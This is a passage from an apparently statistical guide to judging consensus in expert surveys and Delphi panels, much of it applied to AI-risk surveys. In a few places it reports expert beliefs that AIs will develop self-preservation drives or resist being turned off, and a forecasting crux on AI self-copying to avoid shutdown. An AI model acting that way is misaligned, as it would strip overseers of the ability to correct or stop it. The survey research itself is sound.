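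The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about equally on suicide and self-harm and on psychosis, and more on both than on the other problems. The mean absolute deviation was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, 0.602 for responses that might reinforce hallucinations and 0.564 for delusions, compared with 0.461 to 0.495 for the other problems. Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, which their table doesn't quite support. But suicide, self-harm and psychosis are all dangerous, so it is still true that the experts agreed least where a bad answer could do the most damage.

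### Noise, principle or an unclear question

Asking more people and averaging their answers works well when disagreement is noise, meaning that a person might give a different answer on another day. Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists disagreed because they held different professional principles, and averaging answers in that case can produce a position that nobody holds.

Noise alone can't explain the results. If it did, any two psychiatrists would each give the higher score about equally often, but psychiatrist A scored responses higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. On boundaries, A's scores averaged 3.82 and C's averaged 2.13, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses.

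A consistent gap may not reflect a difference of principle, though, because some people give lower marks in general. The negative alpha for boundaries doesn't settle the matter, since a difference in general level can produce a negative alpha by itself. If three people gave every item a 2, a 4 and a 5 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, even though none of them had reacted to the items at all. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. But the ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which suggests that after allowing for their different levels, the psychiatrists leaned weakly in the same direction.

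The interviews are better evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle. Psychiatrist C gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded users that the model was an AI and not a professional, because the model had no information about how isolated they were or whom else they might consult. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and more practice with the rubric might not have changed either. When A gave a 4 and C a 2, the average was a 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with mildly over-directive advice, although neither psychiatrist had described the response that way.

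But the interviews took place after the ratings, so some of the reasons may be rationalisations. One part of the paper's account also conflicts with its rubric. C gave the highest scores on both harm factors, and Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that C saw the responses as more harmful and applied one coherent, demanding standard. However, the rubric defines a 5 for severity as "no foreseeable harm", so unless C read the scale backwards, C considered the responses safer than the others did.

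The wording of the rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. Its description of a 2 for boundaries combines "no disclaimer" with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A response that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends seeing a doctor fits none of the five levels, so two people could interpret it the same way and still give it a 2 and a 4. The rubric could remove this ambiguity by asking separately whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it should. Raters would then disagree on the first question mostly by mistake and on the second mostly on principle.

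Repeat ratings offer a more direct test. If respondents rate some items again a few weeks later and closely match their own earlier answers but not each other's, they are applying stable standards that differ. If they can't match their own answers, much of the disagreement is noise. Repeat ratings are useful here because three people can each be perfectly consistent while disagreeing completely. Tinsley and Weiss reject them as a measure of agreement for the same reason, and also warn that people may remember their earlier answers. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this kind of consistency, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once.

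They recommend calculating reliability for each factor before deciding whether to average, and asking experts to state their approach before they start rating. Both suggestions would work for surveys of AI risks, where one respondent may prioritize the worst possible outcome and another may prioritize harms that are already happening.

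## Setting a consensus threshold and judging Delphi rounds

Statistics such as Kendall's W and the interquartile range measure how much a panel agrees. The organisers then choose a consensus threshold, which is the level of agreement that counts as consensus. Delphi studies rely heavily on thresholds because someone has to decide after each round which items need more discussion.

### The usual rules

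The most common consensus rule requires a minimum share of respondents to agree with an item, for example at least 75% rating it 4 or 5 out of 5. Another requires a given share of answers to lie within one point of the panel's median. A third sets a maximum interquartile range, typically 1 on a five-point scale, according to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*. The same review notes that consensus can mean that panellists agree with a statement or that they agree with each other. A panel that unanimously rejects a statement has consensus only in the second sense, and the first rule would count it as failing to reach consensus.

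The RAND/UCLA disagreement index comes from a method for judging medical procedures on a nine-point scale. It compares the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings (P₃₀ and P₇₀) with a maximum that depends on where those ratings lie:

index = (P₇₀ − P₃₀) / (2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − (P₃₀ + P₇₀)/2|)

An index above 1 means disagreement. The allowed spread is smallest when the ratings centre on 5, because a wide spread there puts people on both sides of the question. In a large panel that answers at random, the 30th and 70th percentiles are 3 and 7. The spread is therefore 4 and the allowed spread is 2.35, so the index is 4/2.35 = 1.7, which counts as disagreement. But if 29% of a panel give a 1 and everyone else gives an 8, both percentiles are 8 and the index is 0.

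### One set of ratings, different verdicts

Suppose 20 respondents rate the severity of a risk from 1 to 5. Two give it a 1, five a 2, four a 3, eight a 4 and one a 5, so the median is 3.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% rate it 4 or 5 | 45% | No consensus |
| At least 75% are within one point of the median | 85% | Consensus |
| Interquartile range of at most 1 | 2 | No consensus |

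The 85% includes five people who consider the risk fairly minor and eight who consider it fairly serious.

All three rules can also miss a minority that strongly disagrees. If four respondents give a 1, eight a 4 and eight a 5, the ratings pass every rule in the table, although a fifth of the panel chose the lowest rating. A two-sided rule would detect such a minority. The protocol for *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home* requires at least 70% of experts to rate a factor 7 or more out of 9 and no more than 15% to rate it 3 or less.

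### How often random answers pass

If people choose at random on a five-point scale, on average 40% of answers will be a 4 or a 5, and 60% will be within one point of the middle (2, 3 or 4). A study that requires 60% of answers to be within one point of the median has therefore set its threshold at about the level expected from random answers. On a three-point scale, every answer is within one point of the middle. The table shows how often 20 random answers would reach three common thresholds.

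| Answers that count | 60% threshold | 70% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 6% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Whichever two neighbouring points have the most answers | 21% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 60% | 25% | 5% |

The middle row is the rule in *Governing rapid technological change*, the Policy Delphi on European AI regulation. It labels consensus "high" when 80% of the panel choose one of two neighbouring points, "medium" at 70% and "low" at 60%. About a fifth of random panels of 20 would earn at least the "low" label, so a "low" result means little. A "high" result is very unlikely to be noise, but its meaning depends on which two points it combines. One statement predicted that governments would severely restrict larger AI models within a few years. The study reports high consensus of 82% for "neutral to unlikely", but half of that is the 41% who chose the neutral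 point. Only 46% of the panel doubted the prediction, with 41% choosing "unlikely" and 5% "very unlikely".

The study's main finding is better supported. 84% of the panel rated resources for enforcement as important for keeping AI regulation up to date, and two-thirds chose the top rating. The discussion section is less careful in describing a "universal consensus" on the need for international coordination, since 86% considered strong global governance desirable. These percentages also represent few people, as 22 of the 203 experts invited answered the first round and 19 people answered the second.

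### Where thresholds come from

*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was percent agreement, which 25 studies used, with a median threshold of 75%. Researchers in 86 studies concluded that they had reached consensus, but only 42 of those studies had specified a threshold in advance. Without one, researchers can decide what counts as consensus after seeing the results.

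Delphi studies still vary in how they define consensus. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 health studies and found that 81% used percentage agreement, mostly with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. Although they excluded studies that didn't define consensus, 61% of those they included didn't report when they had chosen their definition. An earlier review, summarised in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, found cut-offs from 20% to 100%.

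Some definitions of consensus don't measure agreement. Shore, Lefebvre and colleagues (2015), in *Designing a Standardized Laparoscopy Curriculum for Gynecology Residents*, defined consensus as a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80. Cronbach's alpha is a reliability coefficient (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) that rises with the number of ratings it combines. They asked 39 experts and reported an alpha of 0.85. If they calculated it across all 39, the typical correlation between two experts was only about 0.13.

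The popular 75% threshold has little behind it except habit. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* cites the median threshold that Diamond and colleagues found and "accordingly" adopts it. That median describes what other researchers did and is not evidence that 75% is right for any particular decision. It is better to choose a threshold based on how the result will be used. A body that wants to make a safety practice mandatory may need 90% support and hardly any opposition, while a funder drawing up a shortlist can accept much less.

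Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes results as consensus without setting a threshold. When asked whether some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about, 57% agreed, 22% were neutral and 21% disagreed, which Field calls "moderate consensus". Two respondents picked at random would both agree, both disagree or both be neutral 42% of the time, compared with 36% if everyone answered at random. If all 111 respondents rated the statement, the 95% interval for the 57% runs from 48% to 66%, so we can't be sure that most such experts agree. Field also lists the statement that advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives, with 51% agreement, as a point of consensus in one part of the paper and as controversial in another, an inconsistency that any stated threshold would have prevented.

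### Approving of a measure and giving it priority

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of AI governance experts, reported much higher agreement. Of the 92 experts invited from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, 51 (55%) responded. They rated 50 statements about what laboratories should do on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For several practices, including pre-deployment risk assessments and third-party audits, 98% agreed "somewhat" or "strongly".

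This passes any reasonable threshold. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, just over half of those invited would still have been in favour. But the survey's design limits what can be concluded from the result. The researchers chose whom to invite, counted "somewhat agree" the same as "strongly agree", and let respondents endorse all 50 practices without having to choose between them. The survey is good evidence that these experts approved of the practices in 2023, but it doesn't show which one a laboratory with a limited budget should adopt first.

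Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025), in *10 AI Governance Priorities*, had 44 civil society organisations (40 according to the full title) rank ten policy options by priority. An option received 10 points for each first place, 9 for each second place and so on, and its "consensus score" is the average. Legally binding "red lines" for AI systems scored highest, at 7.25, and regular AI summits scored lowest, at 3.16.

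The score measures priority rather than agreement. If every organisation had ranked summits last, they would have agreed perfectly, but summits would have scored 1, the lowest "consensus" score possible in a full ranking. The 7.25 for red lines could in principle come from 69% of organisations ranking them first and 31% ranking them last.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of agreement, because Kendall's W depends only on the options' totals. They give a W of about 0.20, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.18 between two organisations' rankings. That W is well above the 0.02 expected by chance with 44 respondents, but it is hard to reconcile with the "overwhelming consensus" on binding measures that Jeanmaire and colleagues report. The true W is probably a little lower. If every organisation had ranked all ten options, the averages would add up to 55, but they add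 up to 48.8, so some organisations must have left options unranked. Those blanks counted as zero, which exaggerates the gaps between popular and unpopular options.

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* that they had hoped for consensus but hadn't found it. In their Delphi study, they began with open questions, then had experts rate 52 ways of addressing the ethical problems of AI, and finally asked them to choose up to three of the 15 highest-rated. The most popular choice, methods for systematically testing AI systems, got 16 votes from 43 respondents, so 63% left it out. By the overlap formula given earlier, two respondents' lists shared 0.53 measures on average, compared with 0.49 if everyone had picked at random.

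That is almost no agreement on priorities, partly because of the survey's design. All 15 options had already done well in the previous round, and it is harder to choose among good options than to separate them from bad ones. Stahl and colleagues suggest other explanations. AI may be too broad a category for this kind of question, and the measures depend on each other, since a law may rely on standards, which may in turn rely on testing.

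### Stability

Agreement is how closely different people's answers match in the same round, while stability is how little the same people's answers change between rounds. A panel that stays split 50–50 after reading each other's arguments is stable without agreeing, and its organisers can reasonably stop and report a settled disagreement. If a panel reaches 80% agreement while a third of its members are still changing their answers, it is not yet stable, and another round might undo the agreement.

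Group totals can hide changes in individual answers. If five people change from "agree" to "disagree" and another five change the other way, the percentages stay the same. Organisers therefore have to link each person's answers across rounds. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, did this with 12 students, using a weighted kappa to compare the importance each student gave a statement in successive rounds. For the statement that the group ranked first throughout, kappa was 0.31 between the first two rounds and 0.71 between the last two, so individual answers became more stable even though the group ranking did not change. Because kappa can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, reporting the share of people who changed their answers is also useful.

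Schifano and Niederberger found that only 9% of studies used stability to decide when to stop, while 30% stopped after a fixed number of rounds. Neither AI Delphi study above could have checked stability. The European one asked different questions in its second round, and only 12 of the 19 respondents had taken part in the first. Stahl and colleagues had to collect anonymous answers as a condition of ethics approval, so they couldn't track individual respondents from one round to the next.

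### What repeated rounds are good for

Besides keeping forceful members from swaying the rest, a Delphi study can remove disagreement that arises only because respondents interpret a question differently. Suppose ten respondents rate the severity of job losses from AI. Six have 2030 in mind and give a 2, while four are thinking of 2050 and give a 5. In a single survey, the panel would simply look divided. In a Delphi study, the organisers notice the problem in the respondents' comments and specify 2030 in the question, and in round two everyone gives a 2. Nobody has changed their mind about AI, but the new result is better because everyone has answered the same question.

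Comments can also show that a question is bad. In the European study, first-round respondents said that some ranking questions were hard to answer and that they considered many of the options equally important, so the researchers dropped rankings from the second round.

### Rising agreement without persuasion

Feedback shows participants what the majority thinks and why. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group when they saw that over 75% of its members agreed. Below that level, some seemed to move deliberately against the group. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round Delphi studies and found that respondents' readiness to conform strongly affected seven of the nine consensus measures they tested. The interquartile range was one of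 the two exceptions, but it was the measure most affected by panel size.

People also drop out, and those in the minority may be more likely to leave. Where panels in Schifano and Niederberger's review didn't grow, they shrank by 19% on average. If 13 of 20 respondents agree with a statement, agreement is 65%. If four of the seven dissenters then leave, the same 13 people make up 81%. In Holey and colleagues' study, agreement with one statement went from 58% to 70% and back to 59% over three rounds, although seven people agreed each time. Two students who disagreed had missed the second round, and a study with a 70% threshold could have stopped after that round and declared consensus.

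Organisers often reword statements between rounds, and Holey and colleagues did so with the stated aim of moving towards consensus. A vaguer statement is easier to accept, so agreement may rise because the statement now commits people to less. The stroke-prevention study revised and recirculated only the statements that had fallen short. This gives failed items a second chance to pass and successful items no second chance to fail. Suppose each of 20 respondents has a 70% chance of agreeing with an item on any given day. It will reach a 75% threshold in the first round 42% of the time, by the second round 66% of the time, and by the third 80% of the time, with no change in anyone's underlying view. (Real respondents tend to repeat their earlier answers, so the effect would usually be smaller.)

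Deleting disputed items has the most predictable effect, which is to raise average agreement. If 18 of 30 items average 85% agreement and the other 12 average 55%, the overall average is 73%. Removing the 12 raises it to 85% even though nobody has changed an answer, and the researchers can truthfully report that the panel reached consensus on every remaining item. This is reasonable in a study that needs a short list of uncontroversial recommendations. In a survey of AI risks, it could remove the risks that most need attention, since experts may disagree most about the rare and extreme ones. Removing items that have already reached consensus is also common, but as Schifano and Niederberger point out, nobody can then check whether that consensus was stable.

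In Vaughan-Graham and Cott's *Defining a Bobath clinical framework* (2016), the panel shrank from 94 physiotherapy instructors to 66 over three rounds, and all 12 revised statements in the last round passed the 80% threshold. Persuasion, rewording and dropout could all have contributed to this agreement, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
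|---|---|
| Persuasion | People move towards answers with better reasons, including minority answers, and keep their new view when asked again later |
| Conformity | People who see only the group's percentages move as much as people who also see its reasons |
| Dropout | The rise disappears when the analysis includes only people who answered every round |
| Rewording | A random part of the panel gets the old wording again and shows no rise |
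| A second chance for failed items | Some items that passed in round one fail when the panel rates them again |
| Deletion | The rise disappears when the average includes the deleted items' last ratings |

Most of this takes little extra work if the organisers plan for it. They need a code that links each person's answers without revealing who gave them, a few items that stay unchanged in every round, and a record of every deletion. Testing for conformity is harder because the organisers have to give different feedback to randomly chosen parts of the panel, and a panel of 15 is too small for that. Dropout is easier to reduce. In an experiment that Schifano and Niederberger cite, 61% responded when the organisers invited everyone to every round, compared with 46% when they invited only those who had answered the previous round.

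## Comparing groups and finding camps

Surveys of AI opinion often lead to claims that experts and the public agree, or that universities and companies are far apart. Most of these claims come from comparing two groups' averages or percentages. As with rankings, whether a gap is statistically significant depends on both its size and the number of respondents. Respondents may also divide along different lines from the groups the survey compares.

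### How small a gap can be significant

To test whether two groups differ in how often they give an answer, divide the gap between their shares by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the share in both groups together. The gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| People in each group | Smallest significant gap near 50% | Smallest significant gap near 4% |
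|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

For percentages, the effect size to report is the gap in percentage points, with its confidence interval. For ratings, it is usually Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Many readers will find the overlap of the two distributions easier to understand. If both are bell-shaped with the same spread, the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 92% for a d of 0.2, 80% for 0.5 and 69% for 0.8. With 2,000 people in each group, a d of just over 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level, even though the distributions overlap by 98%.

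The value of d depends on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, had 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public each rate 15 of 71 scenarios about what AI might do. On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts' average for risk was 19.3 and the public's was 34.7. The published test statistic implies a d of 0.50, but dividing the gap between the averages by the published standard deviations gives 0.27. Those standard deviations apparently describe single ratings, which vary more than a person's average over 15 scenarios. So the two groups overlap by about 80% when comparing people's average ratings and 89% when comparing single ratings.

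### Academia and industry in the UCL survey

In the UCL survey of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues used two-proportion tests to compare worries across sectors. Hype was the main worry of 7% of researchers in companies and 4% of those in universities, a gap of 3 percentage points. The paper gives a combined share for industry and government of 23% of respondents. If about 600 people in companies and 2,860 in universities answered the open question, the 95% interval for the gap is 0.8 to 5.2 points. The gap is probably real, but more than 90% of each group named something other than hype.

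(The paper gives p = .00002 for this gap and for two others. The rounded shares and likely group sizes suggest a value closer to 0.001 for hype, which is still significant.)

The number of tests also matters. Testing all 51 categories of worry against the five variables that O'Donovan and colleagues examined would take 255 tests, and about 13 would have p < 0.05 even if no groups differed. They ran the tests selectively, so there were probably fewer false positives, but the 2-point gap for jobs (9% in companies, 7% in universities) could easily be due to chance.

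These researchers differed more by belief than by employment sector. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who don't think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, compared with 2% of those who do, a gap more than twice as large as the one between sectors.

### "No significant difference" is not agreement

O'Donovan and colleagues report that responses about training data "did not vary significantly" between industry and academia. Among respondents in academic roles, 47% said that AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their work, compared with 43% in industry. If 700 of the 4,260 respondents worked in industry and 3,280 in academia, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 8 percentage points, so the two sectors could hold the same view or differ noticeably.

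Treating a non-significant difference as agreement is a worse mistake in small surveys. With 50 people in each group and percentages near 50%, the groups must differ by about 20 points for the difference to be significant. A researcher could therefore report agreement just by surveying few enough people.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, because the data have to rule out a gap large enough to matter. The procedure has three steps:

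1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, which is the largest gap that would make no difference to the decision.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap.
3. Call the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

The method uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap above the margin and one against an equally large gap in the other direction.

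For example, in the Pew Research Center survey *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 57% of 1,013 experts and 55% of 5,410 American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. The experts had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. The standard error of this 2-point gap is √(0.57 × 0.43/1,013 + 0.55 × 0.45/5,410), or 1.7 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from −0.8 to 4.8 points. If the equivalence margin had been set at 5 points in advance, the groups would narrowly count as equivalent.

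| Opinion | Groups and shares | Gap in points (90% interval) | Significant at 5%? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | Experts 55%, public 55% | 0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | No | Yes |
| Want more control over AI in their lives | Experts 57%, public 55% | 2 (−0.8 to 4.8) | No | Yes, barely |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | Experts 70%, public 66% | 4 (1.4 to 6.6) | Yes | Not shown |
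| Highly concerned about job losses | Experts 25%, public 56% | −31 (−33.5 to −28.5) | Yes | No |
| Training should require explicit permission (UCL) | Academia 47%, industry 43% | 4 (0.6 to 7.4) | No | Not shown |

The last row shows neither a difference nor equivalence, because the survey isn't precise enough to answer the question. With a margin of 10 points instead of 5, the row on inaccurate information would show both, since the difference between the two groups would be statistically significant but too small to matter. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore get the answer they wanted.

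(These intervals treat the Pew samples as simple random ones. Weighting the public sample makes the true intervals slightly wider, and McClain and colleagues caution that the expert results represent only the experts who responded.)

Showing equivalence takes many respondents. If the true figure is 50% in both groups, a study needs about 1,700 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the groups differ by less than 5 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, it needs about 430 per group.

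### What a gap between experts and the public means

The Pew results support McClain and colleagues' conclusion that experts are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public but share some of its concerns. For example, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap is 39 points, with a 95% interval of 36 to 42 points.

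The makeup of each group is worth checking before interpreting a gap between them. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive effect. The gap with the public would still be large, but part of what looks like an effect of expertise depends on the mix of men and women among the experts.

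"Don't know" answers can also create a gap between groups. In a British public survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, only 37% wanted AI companies to need explicit permission for training data, a smaller share than among researchers in academia or industry. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of the public, 49% of academics and 45% of industry researchers wanted explicit permission to be required.

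Comparing two groups' shares shows whether their majorities differ, but very little about whether any two people would agree. In the Pew survey, 55% of both experts and the public were highly concerned about bias, so an expert and a member of the public picked at random would give the same answer only about half the time. On the positive effect of AI, where the groups are 39 points apart, a random pair would still match 46% of the time.

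A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) shows how much people differ within each group. They sorted scientists and members of the public into five types according to the risks and benefits they saw in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Type | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
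| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The two groups overlap by 64%, which is the sum of the smaller share in each row. Scientists are clearly more positive, but they are not united. Two random scientists belong to the same type 30% of the time and two random members of the public 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a scientist and a member of the public. Most of the disagreement is therefore within the groups rather than between them.

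### When two groups' averages correlate

Studies that cover many items often compare the groups' averages instead. Brauner and colleagues found that the experts' and the public's average ratings across the 71 scenarios correlated at 0.734 for how likely each scenario was and 0.855 for how positive it would be. They interpret the higher correlation as a sign of greater agreement between the groups.

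We can learn little about individuals from such a correlation, because averaging removes their differences. In the following example, three experts and three members of the public rank four risks.

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C | Risk D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Expert 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Experts' average | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| Public 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
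| Public 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Public 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Public's average | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

The two groups' average rankings are identical, so the correlation between them is 1. But the average correlation between an expert's ranking and a public respondent's is only 0.11, and between two members of the same group it is −0.33.

For complete rankings without ties, the two levels are linked by a simple formula:

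average correlation between members of different groups = r × √(W₁ × W₂)

Here r is the correlation between the groups' average ranks, and W₁ and W₂ are Kendall's W within each group. In the example, W₁ and W₂ are both 0.11. The civil society organisations that ranked AI policies had a W of about 0.20. If two large groups each had a W of 0.20, a correlation of 0.855 between their average ranks would mean a correlation of only 0.17 between individuals.

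A high correlation also doesn't mean that the averages are close. The experts in Brauner and colleagues' study rated the scenarios about 16 points more positively than the public did, but adding 16 points to every average in one group would leave the correlation unchanged. Noise in the averages does lower the correlation, and each expert average comes from only about 25 ratings, so the correlation between the two groups' true averages is probably higher than 0.855. The study is good evidence that the groups broadly agree on which scenarios are better or worse, but not that individual people do.

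The same caution applies to the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a "relative consensus" between researchers and the British public on AI's harms, partly because both groups most often ticked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This result comes from group totals, and individuals within each group may have ticked quite different harms.

### Looking for camps

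A panel contains camps if its members fall into subgroups that agree internally and differ from each other. The first step in finding camps is to plot the answers, with a histogram of each item for ratings and the histogram of pairwise correlations described earlier for rankings. Two separate humps suggest camps, although a small panel can show two humps by chance.

If the organisers suspect a particular dividing line, such as employer or country, they can compare agreement within and between the subgroups. Suppose a large panel has two equal halves, and the average correlation between respondents is 0.6 within one half, 0.5 within the other and −0.2 between them. The average over the whole panel is 0.175. Another panel might have an average of 0.175 both within each half and between the halves. Kendall's W is the same for both panels, but only the first has camps.

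When there is no obvious dividing line, analysts often use clustering. A common method, k-means, sorts respondents into a chosen number of groups so that each person is as close as possible to their group's average. It produces that number of groups even if the respondents don't form distinct camps. For example, if concern about AI among 100 people follows a single bell curve, k-means with two groups cuts the curve in half. The halves have a Cohen's d of about 2.7, and the split accounts for 64% of the variance. A t-test between them would give a minuscule p-value, but the test is circular because k-means created the groups by separating high scores from low ones.

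Several checks make this mistake less likely:

- Form the clusters from half the items and see whether they also differ on the other half.
- Shuffle each item's answers among the respondents, cluster the shuffled data, and see whether the real clusters are better separated.
- Repeat the clustering on random subsets of the panel and see whether the same people stay together.

None of these checks is enough alone. If people range smoothly from relaxed to very worried, their answers to different items will be correlated, so the real data will cluster more strongly than the shuffled data and the clusters will also differ on new items. A plot of each person's overall position can help distinguish two camps from a smooth range by showing whether there is a gap in the middle.

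### Field's two viewpoints

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints". Experts in the first group see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that claims of catastrophic risk are overstated. Those in the second group see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

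Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Safety researchers came mainly from a fellowship programme in which Field also took part. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 to 5, and Field calculated the correlations between the ratings. Each of the two viewpoints is a set of beliefs that correlate with each other.

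That is evidence that the beliefs are correlated, but not that people fall into two groups. Field's network of beliefs includes correlations as low as 0.25. If two beliefs had that correlation and both followed bell curves, 58% of people would be on the same side of the median for both, compared with 50% if the beliefs were unrelated. Many respondents could easily hold some "tool" beliefs and some "agent" beliefs. To show that there are camps, Field would have to show how the respondents are distributed.

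A few people may also account for much of the pattern. The published shares by occupation are consistent with 86 respondents, eight of them safety researchers, and the average ratings for the safety researchers are consistent with seven respondents. Safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average rating of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show whether the two viewpoints also divide the rest of the field. The gap between academia and industry is only 0.3 points, and with about 14 people from industry, the sample is too small to show whether the two sectors differ or agree.

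Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. Only 15% of respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. This fits, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its risks. Field also had respondents read a short article and then rate the statements again, which better tests whether information changes views. The shifts were small, and the data couldn't establish that the articles had any effect, though reading one short article doesn't make someone familiar with the research.

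### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

Two groups can disagree widely because each misunderstands the other, in which case discussion should narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of whether this explains disagreement about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

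Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

| | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 points |
| End | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points |

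The gap narrowed by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project, so the debate itself may have had a smaller effect. The concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close the gap by only about 5%. An earlier, larger tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg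 and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group materially changed the other's views.

On other questions, the two groups were much closer. The median probability that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of severe outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Much of their dispute was about timing. The median year by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

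The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the project can't show that experts in general form two camps. A panel recruited from both ends of a smooth range of opinion would have the same gap in the middle. The concerned participants also disagreed among themselves about which dangers from AI were most likely, as did the sceptics.

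## Reading agreement in probability forecasts

Reports usually summarize a panel's probability forecasts with a median, a mean or the share of respondents above some threshold. Any one of these figures can be the same for a deeply divided panel and a nearly unanimous one. In 2023, the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction became one of the best-known claims about AI risk. It came from the median answer to a question that 162 people answered.

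### Two panels with the same median

Suppose two panels of nine forecasters estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

| | Tight panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
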